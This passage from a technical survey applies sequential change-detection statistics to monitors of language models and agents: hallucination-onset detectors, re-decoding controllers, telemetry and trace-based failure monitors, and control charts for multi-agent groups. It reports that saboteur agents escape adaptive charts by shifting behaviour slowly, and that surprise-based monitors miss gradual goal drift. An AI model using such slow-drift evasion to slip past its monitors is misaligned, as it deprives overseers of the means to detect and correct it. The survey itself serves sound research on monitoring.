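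A confirmation rule can still use up most of the available time. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a last-resort monitor that works alongside a car's main driving software. For objects crossing the car's path, the monitor gave a false braking command in only 1.1% of harmless cases, but it missed 24% of the collisions that braking could have avoided. Its commands came on average 0.35 seconds before impact would have occurred.

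That monitor can react quickly to an object that has just appeared. Once the object has been visible for three scans, the monitor generally waits for consecutive urgent readings, because the main software is supposed to deal with the object first. In Tempe, the main software had detected the pedestrian more than four seconds before it recognized the emergency, so a backup designed this way might also have reacted late.

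## Detecting where a language model begins to hallucinate

A monitor that checks a language model's answer as the model writes it also has little time to wait for confirmation. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a hallucination, or made-up passage, often lasts fewer than ten tokens. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the first made-up token as a change point and measures how many more tokens appear before a monitor raises the alarm.

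### Turning text into a stream of evidence

Itkin used RAGTruth, a collection of responses by six language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models answered questions about source material, summarized it or turned data into text. Human annotators marked the passages that contradicted the source or had no support in it. Itkin labeled each word inside a marked passage 1 and every other word 0. The change point is the first word labeled 1 in a response.

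Without access to these labels, the monitor uses 33 numbers for each word. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes them in detail. Twenty come from the text itself, such as whether the word appears in the source and how many new words have come in a row. Seven come from a model that estimates whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence. The other six measure how unlikely the word is according to TinyLlama, a small language model. None requires access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer, so the method also works on closed models.

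A live monitor could not compute all of these numbers in time, because the support scores apply to whole sentences and a word's relative position in the answer depends on the answer's final length. The delay tests use the same features, so a live monitor might react more slowly than the results below suggest.

In the training data, 0.44% of the words that follow a faithful word are hallucinated, compared with 90.7% of those that follow a hallucinated word. Hallucinations are therefore rare, but they last about 11 words on average.

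### Learning what each word is worth

The CUSUM rule, used earlier for sonar tracks, needs a log-likelihood ratio for every observation, but nobody knows the true distribution of the 33 related features. Itkin first treated each feature as an independent bell curve, and the resulting monitor took about 41 words to react.

The better version learns the score from the labels. A recurrent network processes the answer from left to right, keeping a summary of earlier words, and estimates the probability that the current word is hallucinated. Itkin converts this probability to log-odds, which can replace a log-likelihood ratio because the two differ only by a constant if the network's probabilities are correct. Each word adds its log-odds minus k to the running sum, where k is halfway between the average log-odds of faithful words and that of hallucinated words. On average, a hallucinated word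 raises the sum by 0.82 and a faithful word lowers it by 0.82, but the sum cannot fall below zero.

This monitor has two memories. The network's scores already depend on earlier words, and the running sum then adds those scores up. Neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.94, so the sum counts much of the evidence more than once.

### The shortest possible delay

How fast any monitor can react depends on how different hallucinated words look from faithful ones. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation after the change:

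D = Σ p₁(x) ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)]

Here p₁(x) is the probability of observing x after the change, and p₀(x) is its probability before. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The failed agent in the first section is flagged on 30% of its steps instead of 5%, which gives 0.32 nats per step.

For a large average run length, the shortest possible delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

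The logarithm appears because strong evidence rarely arises by chance. Ordinary text produces h nats of false evidence about once every eʰ observations, so a run length of 100 requires a threshold of about ln 100 ≈ 4.6. After the change, the sum rises towards that threshold by D per observation.

At 0.5 nats per token, a run length of 100 gives a delay of 4.6/0.5 ≈ 9 tokens, and a run length of 10,000 gives a delay of about 18. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer adds only nine tokens of delay. Doubling the information per token would halve the delay at either run length.

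This law assumes that the observations are independent, that they follow one distribution before the change and another after it, and that the change is permanent (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). The statistician Gary Lorden proved that, as the run length grows, no rule can beat this delay in the worst case, and CUSUM approaches it.

Itkin estimates D at 3.5 nats per word, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 words at a run length of 100. Another estimation method gives 2.8 nats per word and a minimum delay of 1.6 words. Neither delay is a strict minimum at such a short run length. The formula gives a minimum of 1.0 word for a monitor that could read the labels, but such a monitor would recognize a hallucination at its first word, with no delay.

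### What the detectors achieved

The test set contained 2,700 answers, 943 of which had at least one hallucination. Itkin tuned every detector to run for an average of 100 faithful words before raising a false alarm.

| Detector | Average delay when it detects | Answers counted as detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each word | 30.8 words | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each word | 17.9 words | 40% |
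| Recurrent network, no running sum | 13.4 words | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 words | 24% |

Most of the improvement came from better scores. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one shortened the detection delay by 12.9 words. Adding a running sum to the nonlinear score cut another 4.5 words, and replacing that score with the recurrent network's cut 1.9 more, though this last gain could be due to chance. Memory, in the form of the running sum, thus accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain over the linear detector.

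The best delay is still about nine times the theoretical 1.3 words. Itkin attributes somewhat more than half of this gap, on a logarithmic scale, to the score, which provides only 0.78 nats per word. At that rate, the theoretical delay is (ln 100)/0.78, or 5.9 words. The remaining factor of two is not fully explained. A standard correction for correlated scores predicts a delay of 126 words, far longer than the detector's actual delay.

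Recalibrating the network's confidence cannot close the gap, because multiplying every score by the same number means the threshold must be multiplied by it too. Itkin also tried to add information by having the model answer five more times and checking whether the new answers contradicted the original. This added an estimated 0.83 nats per word to the features, but the retrained detector was no faster. Part of the difficulty is that hallucinated words differ from faithful ones mainly in how widely their features vary, while the running sum responds to a shift in the average. In the raw features, that shift provides only 0.40 nats.

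The formula also assumes that each word brings independent evidence, but several features are averages over recent words, so each word adds less new information than assumed. Itkin concludes that the true gap is at least as large as the reported one. But less evidence per word would lengthen the minimum delay and so shrink the gap.

### False alarms per word and per answer

Itkin counts false alarms per faithful word because the law for the delay uses that unit. The share of answers without hallucinations that trigger a false alarm would depend on the answers' length as well as on the detector. To estimate the run length, Itkin joined the 1,757 answers without hallucinations into one stream and divided the number of words by the number of alarms.

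A run length of 100 words is very short for someone reading the answers. If false alarms were independent, about 70% of sound 120-word answers would contain at least one. Limiting that share to 1% would require a run length of about 12,000 words. At 0.78 nats per word, this would raise the delay given by the formula from 5.9 words to 12. The actual delay at a run length of 100 was already twice what the formula predicted, and Itkin tested run lengths only up to 200.

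Early false alarms also reduce the share of hallucinations that a detector is counted as detecting, because Itkin treats an alarm before the first hallucinated word as a miss. This probably explains why the recurrent CUSUM's share rose from 19% at a run length of 50 to 32% at 200. The longer run length requires a stricter threshold, which would normally lower the share detected but here also reduces early false alarms.

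### When the hallucination ends before the alarm

The classical law assumes that the change is permanent, so it is still present when a late alarm goes off. But hallucinations end, often quickly, and their median length in Itkin's companion paper is five words. The best detector takes 11 or 12 words on average to go off. If lengths follow the simple model, in which a hallucination has a 90.7% chance of continuing at each word, only about a third are still in progress by then.

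Itkin argues that an average length of 11 words is enough for the classical theory to apply. The analysis covers only the first hallucination in each answer and leaves open how to restart the detector afterwards. The test also counts an alarm as a detection if it occurs in the faithful text after the hallucination.

Under this rule, a monitor that ignored the text could do about as well as the linear detector. Suppose it raised an alarm at random on 1% of words, which also gives a run length of 100, and each answer had 50 words before the hallucination began and 75 from there to the end. It would get credit for 32% of hallucinations, with an average delay of 32 words. The linear detector got credit for 31%, with an average delay of 30.8 words.

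Itkin also reports a stricter average that counts each miss as a delay lasting all the words left in the answer. The detectors averaged 56 to 66 words this way, and the random monitor would average about 61. The recurrent detector's short delay when it does go off is good evidence that it responds to hallucinations, but its 24% is not a reliable estimate of the share it recognizes.

A late alarm can still prompt a check of the whole answer, but a monitor meant to stop the false passage from appearing needs a different measure, the probability of an alarm within a set number of observations after the change. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) studies rules that maximize this probability for a given average run length.

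If only an alarm on the first changed observation counts, the best rule has no memory and simply compares each observation with a threshold. If the second observation also counts, the best rule remembers one previous observation. It adds the evidence for a change that began just now to the evidence for one that began a step earlier:

Λ(now) + Λ(previous) × Λ(now)

where Λ is an observation's likelihood ratio. Evidence from before that no longer matters, since a change that old is already past the deadline. The threshold also varies with the latest evidence, because evidence that is still inside the window next time makes it more worthwhile to wait.

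In one of their simulations, the change provides 0.5 nats per observation, as in the example above, but the monitor has only two observations to detect it. The table gives the probability of success in the worst case tested, at a run length of about 100.

| Rule | Detected within two observations |
|---|---|
| Best rule for a two-observation window | 19.2% |
| No memory | 17.6% |
| CUSUM | 9.9% |
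| Shiryaev–Roberts | 2.3% |

CUSUM does worse than a rule with no memory because its threshold has to allow for evidence that builds up by chance over a long time, while two observations after the change add only 1 nat on average. At a run length of 20, where thresholds are lower, CUSUM succeeded 43.2% of the time, almost as often as the best rule (45.5%).

Tajer and Heydari also show that detection becomes nearly certain for long run lengths if the window stays sufficiently longer than ln(average run length)/D. For Itkin's detector at a run length of 100, that ratio is already 5.9 words, longer than the median hallucination. Under a strict limit on false alarms, most hallucinations would therefore end before the detector could reliably catch them.

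The law also assumes that every observation after the change is equally informative. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found that this did not hold for the generating models' own uncertainty on RAGTruth. They measured how often a hallucinated token receives a more suspicious score than a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucination and barely above 0.5 for later tokens. Once a model has written the wrong name, the rest of the sentence may follow from it without raising the model's uncertainty again. A monitor that relies on this signal has to act on the first token or remember it, because later tokens add little evidence.

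Signals from inside the model may allow faster detection. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports alarms an average of 1.2 tokens after a factual error begins. It also reports 71.8% precision and 68.4% recall on made-up names and other entities. Without the average run length at the alarm threshold used, we can't tell how much of the advantage over Itkin's detector comes from tolerating more false alarms.

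### Going back and trying again

An alarm can also trigger a correction. In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) built a controller that makes a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model back up and rewrite part of its reasoning. The model is stored at low precision to save memory, and it can get stuck repeating itself. The controller checks for repetition and unusual changes in the model's confidence, so it detects unproductive reasoning rather than false statements.

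The detector scores overlapping windows of 64 tokens, moving forward 32 tokens at a time. For each window it calculates q, the share of reference windows from a similar position that look at least as suspicious. It adds to a running sum when q is small and subtracts when q is ordinary, so a window in the most suspicious 1% adds about 1.7 and one in the middle subtracts about 0.6. For one set of mathematics problems the alarm threshold was 11.43, which takes about seven of those most suspicious windows in a row to reach.

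After an alarm, the controller finds the point where the sum last started rising from zero, goes back another 64 tokens and deletes everything after that. It also restores the model's stored calculations, the record of repeated phrases and the monitor's own state to match the shortened text. Otherwise, the monitor's sum would still include evidence from the deleted text. The model then continues with slightly different settings that discourage the same repetition. The controller allows at most three new attempts.

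On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, each attempted three times, accuracy rose from 54.73% to 56.40% with the controller, and the model generated 5.1% more tokens. The controller corrected 53 wrong answers and made 28 correct answers wrong. Similar interventions made at random gave an accuracy of 54.60%, but they occurred in only 9.4% of attempts, compared with 22.6% for the controller.

The choice of memory seems to have mattered little. In a smaller test, a version whose sum did not reset at zero reached the same accuracy, 56.2%. A version that always went back 1,024 tokens reached 56.8%, so locating where the trouble started brought no measurable benefit. Deleting text without changing how the model continued was worse than doing nothing. On a harder set of problems, Omni-MATH, the full controller had no measurable effect: 16.60% of answers were correct with it and 16.67% without it.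 Ettifouri and colleagues suggest that most errors there may come from a lack of ability, which another attempt doesn't fix.

They call the controller "CUSUM-shaped" because they claim no guarantee about its false alarms. For one type of guarantee, Saha and Ramdas require that, when nothing has changed, the expected value of the monitor's statistic at stopping be no greater than the expected number of observations by then, whatever rule decides when to stop. An alarm threshold of A then ensures an average run length of at least A.

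The controller's sum is the logarithm of such a statistic, so a threshold of 11.43 would ensure an average of at least e^11.43, or about 92,000, windows between false alarms. This assumes that q is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 in healthy reasoning, regardless of earlier windows. But neighboring windows share half their tokens, so one suspicious window makes the next more likely to be suspicious.

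The calibration data suggest that the condition fails badly. Three of 62 healthy runs set off an alarm, and even if all 62 had reached the limit of 20,000 tokens, they would have contained fewer than 39,000 windows. Ettifouri and colleagues therefore chose the threshold from the observed alarm rate and judged the controller by its effect on accuracy. They could not measure the detection delay because they had no labels for where the reasoning first went wrong. A proven run length would not have made up for the missing labels, since it limits alarms on healthy reasoning but does not ensure that the remaining alarms find mistakes.

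## Detecting failures in AI agents against a record of normal runs

Itkin's hallucination detector learned from passages that people had marked as false. Developers of AI agents rarely have such labels, but they usually have records of runs that went well. A monitor can use these records to learn what a normal run looks like and raise an alarm when a new run differs from it. This record of normal runs is a second, longer memory alongside the running score, and it can also go out of date.

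### From telemetry to an alarm

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a monitor that uses only an agent's telemetry, the measurements recorded at each step. The basic version uses 43 numbers per step. Thirty-two are a rough fingerprint of the agent's text, four describe how unlikely that text was under the model's own probabilities, and the rest describe the action, such as which tool the agent called, how long the step took and whether it caused an error. The monitor treats these groups as three separate channels.

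For each channel, a small recurrent network keeps a summary of the earlier steps and predicts the next one. Its internal connections are random and fixed, and only the last layer is trained, on healthy runs alone, which takes 1.7 seconds. When the next step arrives, the monitor squares the error in each number, scaled by the usual error in healthy runs, and takes the largest result. The step's surprise is the average of these largest values over several networks.

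The monitor then standardizes the surprise, subtracts an allowance and adds the result to a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Each of the three channels has its own sum, because a change in the four uncertainty numbers would hardly show in an average over all 43 numbers. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest of the three sums crosses a threshold.

Dubey sets the threshold by running the monitor on additional healthy runs, recording the highest sum in each, and choosing a value that only 5% of those sums exceed. This limits the rate of false alarms per run, not per step. The precision of that limit depends on the number of healthy runs. With 15 runs, the fewest Dubey accepts, the highest sum overall is about the best threshold available, and a new healthy run has a one-in-sixteen chance of exceeding it.

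The separate sums seem to matter more than the networks. In a simulated comparison, a fully trained network did better than Dubey's random networks once it had the same sums.

### Steps left after the failure begins

The data consist of 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, from three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. (Dubey writes in the introduction that 770 of these runs used live agents with real tools, but in a later section that all of them did.) In 1,002 runs, Dubey injected a fault at a known step, for example by making a tool fail repeatedly or by changing the agent's goal. The monitor caught 64% of these failures. A memoryless monitor, which measures how far each step is from the average healthy step, caught 43%.

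The difference depended on how many steps the run still had after the fault:

| Steps left after the fault | Detection advantage of the monitor with memory |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 points |
| 9 or more | 40 points |

Suppose a fault raises the standardized surprise to 1.5 on average, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. The running sum of surprise above the allowance then grows by about 1 per step and takes about five steps to reach the threshold, so a run that lasts only three steps usually ends before the alarm. The classical bound on detection delay implies the same problem for any monitor that must wait for evidence to build up.

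The time left in a run after a fault can also make a monitor look better on one model than on another. On a long research task, Dubey's monitor caught 57% of a Qwen model's failures and 38% of Gemini's. But half of Gemini's failed runs ended within four steps of the fault, while half of Qwen's ended within eight. Among runs with similar time left, the monitor caught 56% of Qwen's failures and 53% of Gemini's.

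In data from another project, there was seldom enough time after the failure began. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, collected runs by teams of agents on coding, mathematics and other tasks. They marked the start of a failure at the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correction could still have led to success. Some errors were injected and others occurred naturally. Of the 771 failed runs that Dubey used, 61% ended within three steps of the decisive error, and only 53 had nine or more steps left after it.

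With a 5% limit on false alarms, Dubey's monitor caught 4.8% of these failures, about what an alarm on a random 5% of runs would catch. Roughly three-quarters of its detections were among the 53 long failures, of which it caught 51%. It caught none of the failures that ended within three steps. Zhang and colleagues' own monitor has a language model reread the whole run at every step. It can in principle recognize an error as soon as it happens, but it needs a model call per step, whereas Dubey's takes less than a millisecond.

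A test of security violations has the same limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replays recorded runs through a sequential test, with assumed violation rates of 5% of tasks for a sound agent and 50% for a compromised one. Each violation adds ln(0.50/0.05) ≈ 2.3 to the log-likelihood ratio, and the threshold is 3.0, so an alarm takes at least two violations. Without a monitor, the agents committed only 1.72 violations on average over eight tasks. The paper concludes that over such short periods developers also need access restrictions and checks that don't depend on statistics.

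### Failures that nobody injected

Dubey's monitor did much worse on natural faults than on injected ones, which are easier to study. Of 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed. The agent stopped without an answer in seven, invented a figure in three and mixed in unsupported material in one. The monitor caught one of the three invented figures.

It also ranked the runs badly. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen healthy one, was between 0.31 and 0.42. Chance would give 0.5, so the failed runs usually looked *less* suspicious than the healthy ones. Even when Dubey built the record of normal behavior from runs with the same settings, the monitor raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. These samples are small. A larger test, planned in advance, produced only two of the ten runs with invented content that it needed,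 so Dubey draws no conclusion from it about detection.

When an agent quietly stops, the monitor has little surprise to add up. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or an unfinished tool call caught all seven such failures, with no false alarms.

Two other simple checks also did well. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the results its tools returned, and the other confirms that the agent made every call the task required. In a direct comparison, the two together caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those same data, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93%, again with no false alarms. The checks need no threshold or record of normal runs, but they only work on tasks whose answers a program can check.

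### Two thresholds on the same monitor

The data that Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used in *Automata from Agent Traces* contain many natural failures. Their main example is SWE-agent, which tries to fix reported software bugs. From 2,000 of its runs they built an automaton, a map with one state for each kind of action, such as searching or editing, and arrows showing which kinds follow which. The monitor follows a new run through the map and calculates its cycle rate, a measure of how often the agent revisits states. Failed runs tend to have a higher cycle rate.

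The designer can set the cycle-rate threshold to give few false alarms or to miss few failures. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The fourth column is calculated from the other figures and the failure rate, which together imply a test set of 337 failed and 63 successful runs.

| Cycle-rate threshold | Precision | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average point of alarm |
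|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% | 71% | 39% of the way through |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 37% | 47% |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% | 0% | 59% |

Cho and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold for alerting a person and the highest for stopping the agent automatically. The lowest threshold is less useful than its 86% precision suggests, because SWE-agent failed on 84.3% of these tasks. A monitor that flagged every run would have a precision of 84.3% and catch every failure. If an agent failed on only one run in ten and the monitor flagged the same shares of failed and successful runs as it did here, its precision would drop to 12%.

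At the highest threshold, the monitor caught 38 failures without a false alarm. But the test included only 63 successful runs, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

The automaton has only 25 states, so long successful runs also revisit states often, which may explain why the lowest threshold flags so many of them. A shorter memory might avoid some of these false alarms. In a separate test, a classifier given only the last two transitions of a run reached an AUROC of 0.693. With the last five it reached 0.771, and with the last ten 0.825, about as good as a classifier that used the whole run. Part of this performance may come from how the runs ended, which was informative by itself. On another set of coding tasks, the last ten transitions gave an AUROC of only 0.590.

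### When the record of normal runs goes stale

A record of normal runs is in effect a belief about how a healthy agent behaves, and changing the agent's model can make it false. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs by a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model with the same tasks and tools, its AUROC was 0.527, hardly better than chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885, so the monitor could detect the Llama model's failures once it had a record of that model's normal behavior.

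A stale record does more harm when the monitor adds up surprise across steps. Suppose the new model writes a little differently, so that every healthy step has a standardized surprise of 0.6 instead of 0. With an allowance of 0.5, the sum grows by 0.1 per step and reaches an alarm threshold of 5 after about 50 healthy steps. Such a small difference would barely affect a memoryless monitor.

Some features of behavior stay valid longer than others. Cho and colleagues trained failure predictors on one model's customer-service runs and tested them on another's. The average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786, a much smaller drop than in Dubey's test. Agents with the same tools go through much the same sequence of actions whichever model runs them, while wording and timing differ. (The predictors had also learned from labeled failures, so the two tests are not strictly comparable.)

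If the operator knows when the model changes, they can renew the record at that point. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Prasanjit Dubey and Huo, 2026) tested this on a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The system returns a set of possible answers, and the operator wants at most 10% of sets to miss the correct one. When a smaller model replaced a larger one, a threshold calibrated on fresh questions kept the miss rate at 9.9% on average, while one based on the old model's scores let it rise to 16.4%.

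A monitor can keep its accumulated evidence when its record of normal runs is renewed. Dubey and Huo keep a running total of evidence that the miss rate is above the permitted level, and carry it over whenever the system changes. In a simulation, the system changed every 100 questions and the miss rate was four percentage points too high throughout. The monitor that kept its evidence detected the problem in 99.9% of cases. Two versions that started again after each change, and had to divide their false-alarm allowance among the restarts, detected it in only 0.6% and 4.5% of cases, because four extra misses per 100 questions are too few to establish a problem before the next restart. The method requires the correct answer to each question soon afterwards, which is often unavailable when monitoring agents.

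### A baseline that moves with the system

Behavior can also change gradually, without a model swap. Agents that learn from one another will drift away from any fixed record of normal runs even if nothing is wrong, so *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) lets the baseline change over time.

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, raises an alarm when a measurement falls more than k standard deviations from its usual average. To get one measurement for a whole group of agents, Helm and colleagues regularly ask all of them the same questions, turn the answers into vectors and reduce the differences over time to a single number. A fixed chart takes its average and standard deviation from an early period. An adaptive chart recalculates both from the latest observations, in this case the last 200.

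Five simulated agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, answered questions from memory and learned by asking each other. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time. A fixed chart based on steps 100 to 300 soon raised repeated false alarms as the group kept learning. The adaptive chart stayed mostly within its limits.

They then made one agent a saboteur. From step 400 it answered with a planted phrase, with a probability that rose to 75%. The adaptive chart clearly detected the rise when it took 10 steps, but when it took 800, the chart's limits moved along with the group and the chart showed little. The slow attack also did more lasting damage. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply and then partly recovered after the fast attack, but declined steadily and stayed lower after the slow one.

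Any lasting change disappears from an adaptive chart once it fills the window. Suppose the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and jumps by 3, the window is 200 steps long and k is 3. If the measurements are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of an alarm changes as follows:

| Steps since the jump | Upper limit of the chart | Chance of an alarm at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 50% |
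| 10 | 3.7 | 23% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 9% |
| 50 | 5.7 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.005% |
| 200 | 6.0 | 0.3% |

The chart will almost certainly sound an alarm in the first ten steps. If nobody acts on it, the chart soon goes quiet. Halfway through the window, it is even less sensitive than before the jump, because the mixture of old and new values inflates the standard deviation. After 200 steps, the alarm rate is back to 0.3%, the same as if nothing had changed. This is an unusual kind of stale clearance, in which the fault has become the chart's baseline.

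If the same change of 3 is spread evenly over 800 steps, the window's average lags by only about 0.38. The chart would raise about three alarms during the change, compared with two if nothing were happening. A CUSUM with the same moving baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the lag is smaller than a typical allowance of 0.5, so the sum doesn't tend to grow. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would catch the slow attack, but it would also add up all the changes caused by legitimate learning.

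Dubey's monitor may have a similar weakness. It predicts each step from the recent ones, so if an agent drifts from its goal slowly enough, every step looks like a natural continuation. All the surprise-based monitors Dubey tested missed slow drift, although they often caught abrupt changes of goal.

Helm and colleagues also simulated much larger groups, with a simple program in place of the language model. In one case, 100 saboteurs among 100,000 agents planted their phrase in the memories of 57% of the others, and the chart raised no more alarms than in a clean group. With a smaller pool of questions, a single saboteur reached all the other agents, but in groups of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80%.

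They prove that, under certain conditions, saboteurs can always escape an adaptive chart by shifting the group slowly enough, up to a limit on the total shift. One condition is that normal measurements keep the same distribution, which they admit does not hold even in their simulation. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every slow attack.

That may be true of monitors that measure only how much behavior has changed. But 40 of the 50 questions in the simulation had answers that never changed. A monitor that compared the agents' replies with a fixed answer key could have detected the falling accuracy without mistaking learning for sabotage.

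Radar engineers face a comparable problem, though Helm and colleagues don't mention it. When they average out stationary clutter, they may also remove a vehicle that moves very slowly. *Vision--RF Cooperative ISAC for Dynamic V2I Networks* (2026) proposes using camera images to find the vehicles and subtracting less of the background in those places. This remedy also relies on independent information about what belongs in the background.

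### Betting on an unknown change

A designer may not know what kind of change to expect. E-valuator, a test described in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), needs score distributions from both successful and failed runs. But the monitor in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) needs only a set of normal examples, because it learns the direction of the change as it runs.

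Before each new observation, the monitor uses the past data to guess what has changed and chooses a score that should be high if the guess is right. For restaurant reviews, this might be whether the review mentions the atmosphere. The return, r, is the new observation's score minus the average score of the normal examples. The monitor's wealth, M, then changes by the rule

M(new) = (1 + M(old)) × (1 + λr)

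where λ is the size of the bet, 0.5 in their tests. The added 1 is a fresh stake at every observation, in case the change is only just beginning. As in the Shiryaev–Roberts test, the total covers all possible starting times.

If nothing has changed, the returns average zero, so the wealth meets Saha and Ramdas's condition for a guaranteed average run length of at least 100 with a threshold of 100. This holds however the monitor chooses its scores, because it must place each bet before seeing the result. If the monitor finds a score with an average return of 0.4, its wealth grows by about 20% per observation, in addition to the new stakes, and reaches 100 after about 16 observations. With an average return of 0.1, it takes about 36 observations.

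The guarantee is exact only if the average score of normal data is known. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a sample and prove that the guarantee holds as the sample grows. In their tests, 30 normal examples were enough.

They tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and AI-drafted clinical notes, but not on agents. In all three tests, the monitors that learned the direction of change detected it faster than every fixed monitor in the comparison except one that was given the true direction. In the restaurant test, the share of reviews that mentioned atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest of the learning monitors used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, and soon arrived at one about atmosphere. A fixed monitor that used sample texts about atmosphere was slower, so even a correct guess about what will change is of limited use if the score measures it poorly.

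The monitor updates its estimate of what has changed, but its set of normal examples stays fixed, so a slow change cannot become part of the baseline as it can with an adaptive chart. The drawback is that the monitor also reports improvements. It correctly detected the difference between the clinical notes drafted before and after an update to the AI that wrote them, but many of the rheumatologists who used the notes said the update had made them better.

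## Memory that fades by the clock or by the action in coding agents

If a monitor's old evidence fades at a steady rate, the designer has to choose whether it fades per second or per observation. For an airport radar the choice makes no difference, because the antenna turns once every 4.8 seconds. With a survival probability of 0.98 per scan, belief in an unseen aircraft halves about every 34 scans, which is always about 165 seconds. But a coding agent may read a file in a second, wait ten minutes for a test suite and then sit idle until a person replies. A score that fades per second and one that fades per action can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same work.

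### The same runs at different speeds

Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, tested a monitor whose score fades with clock time but gains evidence only once per action. The monitor uses HEART, which estimates how frustrated a human developer would be in the agent's place. Eight fixed rules turn each action into changes in modeled emotions, including frustration. The monitor raises an alarm at every action where frustration, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.7. Between actions, frustration falls towards a resting level of 0.10, with the excess halving every 150 seconds. These settings come from psychology, not from records of agents.

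Modgil applied the monitor to 20 recorded runs, each 25 to 59 actions long, in which an agent tried to fix bugs in open-source software. The recordings contain no times, so Modgil inserted the same artificial interval before every action and replayed each run at nine intervals from 0 to 600 seconds, changing nothing else.

| Interval between actions | Runs that reached 0.7 | Later actions still at 0.7 or above | Alarms per run: median (range) |
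|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 of 20 | 100% | 18 (5–47) |
| 1 second | 20 | 100% | 18 (3–47) |
| 5 seconds | 19 | 93% | 16 (0–47) |
| 15 seconds | 14 | 63% | 4 (0–28) |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 16% | 0 (0–5) |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 3% | 0 (0–1) |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 | – | 0 |

At intervals of up to one second, every run set off the alarm, which then stayed on until the run ended. At intervals of 60 seconds or more, the monitor raised almost no alarms, even though the agent made exactly the same mistakes.

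A software error led Modgil to this experiment. An earlier paper, *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), had reported that the alarm was on for 39% to 83% of actions in five runs, and attributed this to agents building up frustration faster than it faded. An audit then found that the software had treated the time between actions as zero, so frustration had never faded.

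According to a later correction to the same paper, none of HEART's eight rules could lower frustration, which matters for both studies. Across the 20 runs, the rules produced 765 signals, none of them negative, although the agents wrote something that sounded like recovery on 43 of 714 steps. The new experiment used the same rules, so practically only the passage of time could lower the score. A missed detection lowers a radar track score, but a passed test had no effect on the frustration score. A monitor that subtracted something for each success might have left the constant-alarm state even at short intervals.

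### Why the interval decides the outcome

To check that HEART itself was not to blame, Modgil built a much simpler monitor that adds 0.15 to a score whenever an action produces an error:

s(new) = min{1, s(old) × 2^(−Δ/150) + 0.15 × e}

Here Δ is the interval in seconds, and e is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The half-life is again 150 seconds, and the alarm threshold is 0.7.

Suppose every action produces an error. With 60 seconds between actions, 75.8% of the old score remains after each gap, so the score climbs from 0.15 to 0.26, 0.35 and 0.42. It levels off at 0.15/(1 − 0.758) ≈ 0.62, where the loss in each gap equals the 0.15 added by each error, so it never reaches the alarm threshold of 0.7. With 1.5 seconds between actions, 99.3% remains, and the score passes 0.7 at the fifth error and reaches its maximum of 1 at the seventh.

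The next table extends the calculation. Its last column gives the share of actions that must be errors to keep the score at about 0.7 in a long run.

| Interval | Score kept from one action to the next | Level with an error on every action | Errors needed to hold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 99.3% | 1 | 3% |
| 5 seconds | 97.7% | 1 | 11% |
| 15 seconds | 93.3% | 1 | 31% |
| 30 seconds | 87.1% | 1 | 60% |
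| 60 seconds | 75.8% | 0.62 | Impossible |

In Modgil's recordings, between 9% and 64% of a run's actions produced errors. That error rate is more than enough to keep the alarm on when actions are 1.5 seconds apart, but almost never when they are 30 seconds apart.

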